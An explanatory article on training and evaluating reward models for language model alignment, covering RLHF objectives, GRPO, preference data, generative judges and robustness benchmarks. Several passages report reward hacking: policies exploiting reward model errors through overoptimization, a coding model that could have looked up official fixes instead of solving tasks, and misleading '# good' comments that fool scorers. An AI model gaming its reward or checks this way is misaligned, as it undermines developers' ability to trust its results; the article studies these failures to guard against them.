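# Reward models for language model alignment: training, ensembles, per-token rewards and reliability off-distribution

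## What is a reward model, and where does it sit in training?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, called a score. Developers train it on comparisons of answers, made by people or by other AI systems, so that it gives higher scores to the preferred answers. They then use the scores to train or steer a language model. Reward models are useful because this training can require scores for far more answers than a team of annotators could read. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage for an open model in which 8,192 answers had to be scored at every step, or nearly a million over 120 steps.

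Reward modeling predates the chatbots that made it famous. Most useful tasks, unlike games, have no built-in score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then optimizing it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The approach assumes that a network can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer is as hard as giving it, but the paper argues that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. The paper does not claim that the approach is certain to work.

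### From imitation to preferences

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token, and the software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The prompt plus the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, the rule that picks actions. The next state is easier to determine than in robotics because it is the current text with the chosen token added, so there is no unknown environment to learn.

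Before using any reward, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning. They collect good answers to many prompts, from people or from stronger models, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. This produces a usable assistant, but one early mistake leaves the model continuing a text unlike any it has imitated, which makes further mistakes more likely. Sun cites a classical result that bounds the total number of mistakes over T tokens, given an error rate of ε on familiar text. The bound grows as T²ε under pure imitation, but only as Tε when the learner practises on its own output and an expert corrects it. With 300 tokens and one error in a thousand, those terms are 90 and 0.3, though they describe upper bounds rather than expected mistakes. Language models have no such expert during training, but this gap is still the core of Sun's explanation for why training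 on the model's own answers can beat imitation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to do that, and it has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt and annotators mark which is better. Two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one, make a preference pair.
2. Fit a reward model to the pairs, commonly under the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in scores.
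3. Optimize the policy. It writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, which Sun follows, numbers the steps differently, with supervised fine-tuning as the first step and both collecting preference data and fitting the reward model as the second. Annotators could in principle score every answer live, without a reward model, but Sun says this rarely happens because of the cost.

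### The objective

If the third step chased the score alone, nothing would stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

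x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy, and π_ref the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage began. D_KL is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how much each nat of divergence subtracts from the objective.

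This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, and the divergence is 0.69 nats. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, because the policy only reweights the reference model's answers.

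For real text nobody can compute this solution directly, because it would mean scoring every possible answer. Training approximates it.

Some current runs leave out the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports training on five sets of tasks with no KL term, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does the same for mathematics. Leaving it out also removes the need to keep a reference model in memory. The omission is probably tolerable in the mathematics run because the rewards come from checked answers rather than a learned preference score. When a program has confirmed the answer, a high score still means a correct answer, even if the model has moved far from its starting point.

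### What best-of-n, PPO and GRPO do with a score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights. A language model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. This requires generating n times as much text. Developers also use best-of-n to make training data. For the chat portion of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several candidate replies from GLM-5, another company's model, and used a reward model to pick the best one for each turn of the conversation.

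PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy's weights. It needs a second learned network, the value function, to estimate the expected final reward given the answer so far. In the simplest version of the calculation, if the value function predicts 1.2 partway through an answer and the finished answer scores 2.0, the tokens from that point did 0.8 better than expected. This difference is called the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. It also clips the update, so that pushing a probability far from its old value on one batch brings no extra benefit. PPO usually uses four networks (policy, reference, reward model and value function), and *Relax* (2026), which describes a large-scale training system, identifies the memory and computation they require as the method's main drawback.

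GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, drops the value function. As *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) lays it out, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a score, and the group itself serves as the yardstick:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually its KL penalty. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed it while working on mathematical reasoning, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the company's R1 model with making it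 popular. NVIDIA used it to train most of the specialist models behind Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 16 answers to each prompt.

### One number for 300 tokens

All three methods start from a score for the whole answer. Suppose the answer runs to 300 tokens. The reward model contributes nothing at tokens 1 to 299, and at token 300 it delivers everything:

$$r_1=\dots=r_{299}=0,\qquad r_{300}=r(x,y)$$

If a 300-token answer is fine until a wrong date at token 140, its low score does not show where the error is. GRPO gives all 300 tokens the same advantage. PPO's value function can in principle detect the drop in expected score at token 140, but only if it has learned to predict the final score well from unfinished answers.

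The early tokens still get some signal. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that implementations apply the KL penalty token by token, through the log-probabilities. Token 12 may therefore receive a small penalty for being less likely under the reference model. This penalty reflects how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether the answer is good.

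Leike and colleagues counted it as an advantage that the user only has to evaluate the outcome. The learning algorithm, instead of the user, has to work out which actions led to that outcome, a task known as credit assignment. With only one number per answer, the algorithm has little information for this task.

### Learned scores and checked answers

When a program can check the answer, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of a reward model. The program might run code against tests, compare the final number with the known solution, or check a proof. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the objective for this case, which is the formula above with a reward of 0 or 1 in place of the learned score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that these rewards are also sparse, since the check usually has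 to wait for the complete answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program that checks answers takes little compute, returns the same score every time, and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned approximation does. It can still be exploited, however. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to repair software, with hidden tests as the reward, its engineers had to delete the later history of each code repository and block downloads from GitHub, because the model could otherwise have looked up the official fix. Developers also have to choose how large the reward for a correct answer should be. The mathematics run without a KL term gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1.1 if the answer was also in the requested format.

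Training in 2025 and 2026 uses both verifiable rewards and learned reward models, with the learned models scoring answers where no program can tell good from bad. In the main reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, NVIDIA ran RLVR and RLHF together and sent each sample to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. A year earlier, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) described the two as separate phases. NVIDIA then trained specialists from the checkpoint that the Super model's main stage produced. The competitive programming specialist's reward came from running its code, while in mathematics and science a language model checked the answers. The chat specialist learned mainly from a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it scores. This model compared each of the policy's replies with a fixed reply from Google's Gemma 4 and averaged the scores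 over several criteria. Finally, NVIDIA trained the final model to match the specialists token by token, using the chat specialist as the target for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

A growing number of methods fall between these two kinds. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric rewards, in which a language model grades an open-ended answer against explicit criteria, one at a time, and the grades are combined into a single score. This extends reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, but the result depends heavily on the grader, a concern that also applies to reward models.

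### Three difficulties

A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons but must score answers that nobody compared. Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that machine learning systems did poorly outside their training data, and treated this as a problem to overcome on the way to learning what users want. The score also arrives only once the answer is complete, so even an accurate score doesn't show which of the 300 tokens deserve the credit.

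The third comes from training itself. The annotators compared answers by the fine-tuned model, but every update changes what the policy writes, and the reward model has to score the new answers using what it learned from the old ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference model growing gradually during reinforcement learning. Where the reward model is wrong about the new text, optimization can exploit the error, so that the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. NVIDIA's engineers saw more of it in Nemotron 3 Ultra as their policies grew, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the policy. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new reward model on Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

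## How is a reward model trained from comparisons?

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Each token has a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, which the output layer turns into next-token probabilities. Developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a single set of weights that turns the hidden state into one number, the score. They then feed in the prompt followed by the answer and read the score at the last token, because in a left-to-right model only that token's hidden state depends on the whole text. Some methods also train the scores at earlier tokens, but the standard loss doesn't use them.

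A new head has random weights, so its first scores mean nothing. Training takes a preference pair, scores the two answers separately, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y⁺ is σ of the difference between the two scores, so lowering the loss makes the recorded labels more probable. Training normally updates every layer of the network, though some developers train only the head to save computation.

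Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the preference probability is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The gradient on the gap has size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and the update raises the first score and lowers the second. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.17 and the gradient 0.69. With a gap of 4 in the right direction, the gradient would be only 0.02. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely gets right therefore have the most influence on training. The gradient never reaches zero, so long training keeps widening the gaps, including those on mislabeled pairs.

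In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) describe a typical small run. They trained for one pass through a public preference dataset in batches of 64, saved the model every 20 steps, and kept the version that ranked the most held-out pairs correctly. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each starting model.

### Scores have no fixed zero

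If both scores in the example rise by 5, to 6.2 and 5.4, the gap is still 0.8 and the loss doesn't change. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Helping or Herding?* that if a reward model r(x,y) fits the comparisons, r(x,y) + C(x) fits them equally well for any C(x) that depends only on the prompt x. A score of 6 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better.

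The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards often does no harm. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant. In the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, the constant multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, so it cancels. The constant does matter if a developer filters a dataset using one cut-off score for all prompts. It also matters when a developer takes the lowest of several reward models' scores for an answer, because a model with a low constant on that prompt will give the lowest score however it ranks the answer against others to that prompt.

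Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant with a centering penalty, which adds a term to the loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

with a small positive η. The scores 6.2 and 5.4 incur a penalty of 134.6η, and 1.2 and 0.4 incur 2.56η. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 incur none and have the same gap, so training settles there. (Their formula has a plus sign in front of this term in an objective to be maximized, but the text makes it clear that they mean a penalty.) *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, uses the same term in its loss and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

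Centering sets the free constant in a reward model's scores, but it adds no information about quality. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another will all score around zero. To get an absolute scale, developers need labels on single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on such labels have no free constant.

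### How much do wrong labels matter?

Annotators often disagree. *DMoERM* (2024) reports a consistency rate of only 60–75%, citing three studies from 2019 to 2023. Random choices would give 50%. In its own experiment, annotators agreed more often on which of two creative texts was better if they first scored each text on five qualities, such as readability and logic.

Random labeling mistakes do less damage than these figures suggest. Suppose careful annotators would prefer the first answer 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels then get flipped by accident. The first answer still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). It still ranks higher, but the reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this by flipping labels at random. Accuracy stayed the same until the noise passed a threshold, while the models became less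 confident in their predictions.

Annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this with annotators who choose correctly with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true difference in quality and β is how careful they are. At β = 0 they guess, and at β = 1 they get a pair with a true gap of 0.8 right 69% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes β = 1, so this kind of disagreement helps the reward model learn how large the gap is. Shared bias is a worse problem than noise. If all annotators favor the longer answer, they will agree with each other, and collecting more of their labels will reinforce the mistake.

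Developers can also ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on these graded labels using ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered categories. It reports that the models were better calibrated and made weaker predictions where the preference was subtle.

### Careful labels or more pairs?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, provide the most detailed evidence on whether quantity can make up for quality in preference data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected about 26 million of them in two stages. They then trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the selected pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

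1. In the first stage, people labeled a small "gold" set under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed, and they remained responsible for the verdict. Language models labeled a larger "silver" set, on which the team trained a reward model. Where that model did badly on the gold set, the pipeline fetched up to eight similar unlabeled pairs for each error. Language models then labeled these, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
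2. The second stage needed no people. A reward model trained only on the gold set checked the labels of the remaining pairs. A pair passed if its label agreed with this model and also with either the language model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

The 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Training on 290,000 curated pairs from an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the dataset was enough to beat that 70-billion-parameter model, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small seed dataset brought no improvement. An experimental model that included some of the discarded pairs with their labels swapped averaged 88.6, so many of those pairs had apparently been mislabeled rather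 than uninformative.

Human checking made the biggest difference. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which is probably noise, while human curation added 2.3. A second test compared ways of working for the annotators, starting from a model that scored 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
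| Also notes on the task and the qualities to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Each row used a different subset of pairs, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation is therefore inconclusive, but the 3.2-point gain with tools is much larger than that shift. Human labels seem worth the money mainly when annotators can check what they are reading.

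More data may also help with some skills but not others. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. The models got steadily better at detecting deceptive answers as data and model size increased, and the larger models got better at judging objective knowledge. Performance on subjective preferences showed no clear trend with either data or size.

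### Synthetic pairs

When there are few human labels, developers can generate more pairs, usually by having a language model write several answers to each prompt and another model rank them. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) compares this with LENS, a method that takes less compute and generates no text. LENS takes the hidden states of existing answers, adds a little noise to a compressed version of them, and decodes the result into new hidden states that keep the original label. A small reward network then trains directly on the hidden states.

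The team started with 1,000 pairs from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants and expanded them to 8,000. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 answers, which a separate, stronger reward model scored. Training on the original pairs gave a score of 1.49 with full fine-tuning and 1.43 with the small network. Synthetic text raised the score for full fine-tuning to 1.93, and LENS raised the score for the small network to 2.20. On a single GPU, the synthetic text method took 5.2 hours and LENS took 0.4 hours.

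Synthetic data can also make things worse. One method labeled pairs by the probability the language model assigned to each answer, and its score fell from 1.49 to 1.32. Drawing new hidden states from a normal distribution, without the learned compression, lowered the small network's score to 0.94. All these scores come from another reward model, so they could reflect its biases, although GPT-4 also preferred models fine-tuned on answers chosen with LENS in 61% of comparisons. The experiments also concern scarce data. Almost any sensible expansion has room to help at 1,000 pairs, which is a very different situation from Skywork's 40 million.

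### Starting model, size and epochs

The choice of starting model matters about as much as many changes to the data. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs. Replacing the default choice, Meta's Llama 3, with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%. Supervised fine-tuning of the starting model raised the score from 72.9 to 84.2 for a reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, a relative gain of 15.5%. The alignment stages that followed fine-tuning lowered the score by 3% to 5%.

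These results don't point to one best family. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 usually beat Llama, but when Liu and colleagues trained on their 26 million pairs, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 and the newer Qwen3 8B only 79.3. Developers probably have to test a few candidates on their own data. They also have to consider how the reward model will be used. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reinforcement learning could go considerably worse when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, even if the reward model did well on the benchmark.

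Larger reward models score higher, with diminishing returns. The Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. Older results show smaller gains. Eisenstein and colleagues found that going from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy on a helpfulness dataset from 66.7% to 69.2%. *RewardUQ* also identifies size and starting model as the two most important choices, but it measures a combination of accuracy and confidence. Larger models gain less on that measure, partly because they are more overconfident.

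*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to the trade-off between size and data:

$$\text{Accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\cdot10^{4}}$$

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons raised accuracy about twice as much as doubling the parameters. The fit was rough and covered only one helpfulness dataset. On a summarization dataset, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so no formula of this kind would have fit.

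An epoch is one pass through the training data, and for years the standard advice was to stop after one because reward models overfit quickly. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) mentions this rule but reports needing up to two epochs for some datasets, and even after five, the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs had not dropped much. Malik and colleagues also found that more than one epoch can help. Held-out accuracy, which both Ahrabian and colleagues and *A Long Way to Go* tracked, is a safer guide than a fixed number of epochs.

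### Reward models that write before they score

A reward model with a scalar head computes its score in a single pass through the network. A generative reward model, such as the one that scored NVIDIA's chat specialist, keeps the language model's ordinary output layer, so it can write text before it gives a score or picks the better response. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), when a generative reward model judges by a rubric, the criteria may come with the prompt, or the model may write them before judging.

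The main drawback of a generative reward model is that it must write text, which a scalar model doesn't. If it writes 500 tokens about each answer, a training step with 8,192 answers, as in NVIDIA's run, requires about four million extra tokens. In return, developers can read why an answer scored badly. *SHE* (2025), which describes a system for judging the relevance of shopping search results, reports the lack of such explanations as a problem with its scalar model. The gain in quality was small. A scalar reward model raised the system's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 77.04 to 77.31, and a generative one raised it to 77.66.

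Malik and colleagues tested all three types on RewardBench 2. In most of its categories, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, and LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter rubric-based model.

| Category | Scalar (Skywork, 8B) | Judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Rubrics (LMUnit, 72B) |
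|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 54.4 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 72.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 91.3 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 96.8 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 90.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

The scalar model had the best average despite its size, but the judge was far better at mathematics, where it can work through the problem before deciding. Liu and colleagues found something similar on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8 with little reasoning and 86.2 with a lot, compared with 80.0 for the Skywork model. It did better on coding and reasoning tasks, while the Skywork model was ahead on knowledge questions, 76.6 to 67.5. Both comparisons use judges from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should do better because a judge's accuracy depends on the language model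 behind it.

Rubrics give less predictable results. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares several approaches across three general benchmarks. The scalar Skywork model averaged 90.3, a method that learns its rubrics 87.2, and a judge without rubrics 87.0. When a model wrote its own rubrics, the average dropped to 78.5. The learned rubrics were much better than the scalar model at checking precise instructions (81.9 against 64.1 on RewardBench 2), and much worse at safety (72.4 against 96.7), for which Skywork had dedicated training data. Part of the difference may be that an instruction such as "don't use the letter u" is much easier to turn into a criterion than good judgment about a borderline request.

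In *OpenRubrics* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and judge with them raised its average score from 57.7 to 70.1. Taking a vote over five of the trained model's judgments raised it to 73.0, but used about five times the compute. A policy can exploit whatever a rubric leaves out, according to the survey, so a higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better answer.

Two papers from October 2026 try to reduce the computation needed to run such judges. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the written reasoning into a sequence of internal vectors, so the model doesn't have to write it out. *EnGRICH* (2026) generates and checks rubrics only during training, so the finished reward model writes its judgments without them. For each training example, the system writes several assessments and rubrics and checks every assessment against every rubric, so eight assessments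 and four rubrics can require 32 checks.

### One taste and one ranking

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, as if all annotators shared the same preferences and differed only by chance. If 60% of them prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is only 0.41. In principle, a reward model trained on every annotator's label should therefore learn small gaps for pairs that divide annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found instead that the predicted gaps on these pairs were similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed, even when training used all the individual labels. A policy trained on such scores learns to firmly take one side on questions where people disagree.

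One reply is to collect richer labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that graded preferences make the model more cautious on close pairs. Some reward models instead predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, which developers combine with weights. Different weights could represent different tastes, though someone still has to choose them. A more pragmatic reply is that the simple model works. Liu and colleagues got their results with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and among reward models based on Gemma 2 27B, no modified loss beat it on average. They caution that this may not hold for other models. The result also doesn't answer the objection about taste, because most benchmark pairs have a clearly better answer and hardly test what happens when people disagree.

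A single score also forces preferences to be transitive. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A group's preferences can violate this even when each member's are transitive. Suppose three annotators rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%.

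A judge that reads both answers together can represent such a cycle, but it doesn't give each answer its own score. Comparing every pair of 16 answers to a prompt takes 120 judgments, while a scalar model needs only 16 scores. For its chat specialist, NVIDIA compares every answer with the same fixed answer, which reduces the number of judgments to 16. This again gives each answer one score and produces a single ranking, which can't contain a cycle.

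## How well does a reward model judge text unlike its training data?

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as its training pairs. In use, the reward model also has to score answers to prompts nobody anticipated and answers in styles the annotators never compared. Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answer styles can affect a reward model differently, so it helps to test them separately.

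A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, while its calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1.39 means 80% confidence, so a well-calibrated reward model ranks 80% of the pairs with that gap correctly. A reward model that ranks only 65% of them correctly is overconfident.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups pairs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 pairs and gets 75% of them right, and is 60% confident on 40 pairs and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

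### Changed prompts and changed answers

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small English-language reward model that ranks summaries of texts. They machine-translated the prompts (the texts), the answers (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Answer | Accuracy | Calibration error |
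|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with only 2.0 points for translating the prompts. The model also became more overconfident when the answers changed, but not when only the prompts did.

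A second experiment inserted, deleted or replaced random words at increasing rates. Accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so calibration was poor on text that was only somewhat unusual. On badly garbled answers confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal text, though it is unclear whether the original labels still hold for such answers. Results on the translated answers were similar to those on text with about 15% of the words changed. The poor calibration on somewhat unusual text is a problem for policy training, where the answers move away from familiar text gradually.

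The low sensitivity to prompts also has a drawback. Accuracy dropped less than the team expected even when the prompts were completely random. A model that can rank summaries without a readable source text is probably judging them by how they are written, because it can't check their facts.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the two scores alone, using the quantity −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This detector rated a translated answer pair as less familiar than a normal one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated prompts, the figure was 63%. One weakness is that the detector's output depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

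These results are old and come from one reward model and one dataset. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a newer comparison in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, keeping the prompts the same and changing only the answers. They trained reward models on answer pairs from a public dataset, on pairs written by the policy they planned to train, and on mixtures of the two. A larger reward model labeled all the pairs. The model trained only on public pairs ranked 76.2% of public pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the pairs written by the policy.

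Part of that drop occurs because the policy's answers are harder to tell apart. Even the reward model trained only on the policy's own pairs scored just 66.0% on them, and it scored 63.0% on the public pairs. Training on the policy's pairs therefore recovered about 7 of the 17.5 points. A reward model trained on a mixture, with the policy's pairs used for three quarters of the prompts, scored 65.6% on the policy's pairs and 73.2% on the public ones.

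### Learning the wrong rule

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 tests to find out what a reward model has learned to reward, which a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal. In each test, they trained a reward model on one set of instructions and tested it on another. Some tests were "extreme", with very different tasks for training and testing. Others were "probing", designed so that following the instruction and imitating a typical human would lead to different choices.

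The extreme tests gave encouraging results. A reward model based on Meta's LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming problems chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. After training on normal Python, it also reached 96% of its achievable accuracy on problems in an altered version of Python.

Reward models did much worse on the probing tests. In one test, the prompt forbids a certain kind of answer but adds that anyone who gives it would receive $100. A reward model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often scored the disobedient answer higher. Reward models also favored common human misconceptions, and scored correct answers above incorrect ones when the instruction was to answer incorrectly. Larger models did better on the extreme tests but, on average, not on the probing ones.

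Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into the GENIES benchmark and compared seven training methods on it. Standard fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy on test data of the same kind as the training data. On the 15 shifts, it gained only 4%, out of a possible gain of about 48%, over a baseline that picked the answer that was more predictable to the language model. The best method, which uses a direction in the hidden states to separate good answers from bad ones, gained 12% but was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

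The team chose these shifts partly because standard fine-tuning failed on them, so the figure doesn't mean that reward models fail on 40% of unfamiliar tasks. The models are also from 2023, and newer ones may well do better. A reward model can transfer well between distant subjects even when it has learned a wrong rule, because the wrong rule and the right one favor the same answer in most ordinary text.

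### How benchmarks test for this

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model prefers the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025 the top models scored 95% or more. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) showed in *reWordBench* that some of this success depended on how the answers were formatted. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every correct solution gave its final answer in a box, and every wrong solution gave it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the accuracy of some models fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

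This is one of 28 changes in reWordBench, all of which preserve either the meaning of the text or the correct ranking. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech recognition mistakes. Others are deliberately misleading. For example, one adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one, without changing what the code does.

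Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all near the top of RewardBench, on changed versions of the benchmark's text. Every kind of model lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance, and even natural changes caused large drops. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. A small difference on the original benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

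According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench (2024) tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and resist biases towards a particular style. Suppose one answer gives the right date in a plain sentence, and another gives the wrong date under a neat heading with bullet points. A model that scores the second answer higher is rewarding presentation over substance. RM-Bench therefore also tests whether a model responds to changes in substance, whereas reWordBench mostly tests whether its ranking stays the same when the substance is unchanged.

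Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original benchmark and to avoid material that models may already have seen. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the researchers checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original.

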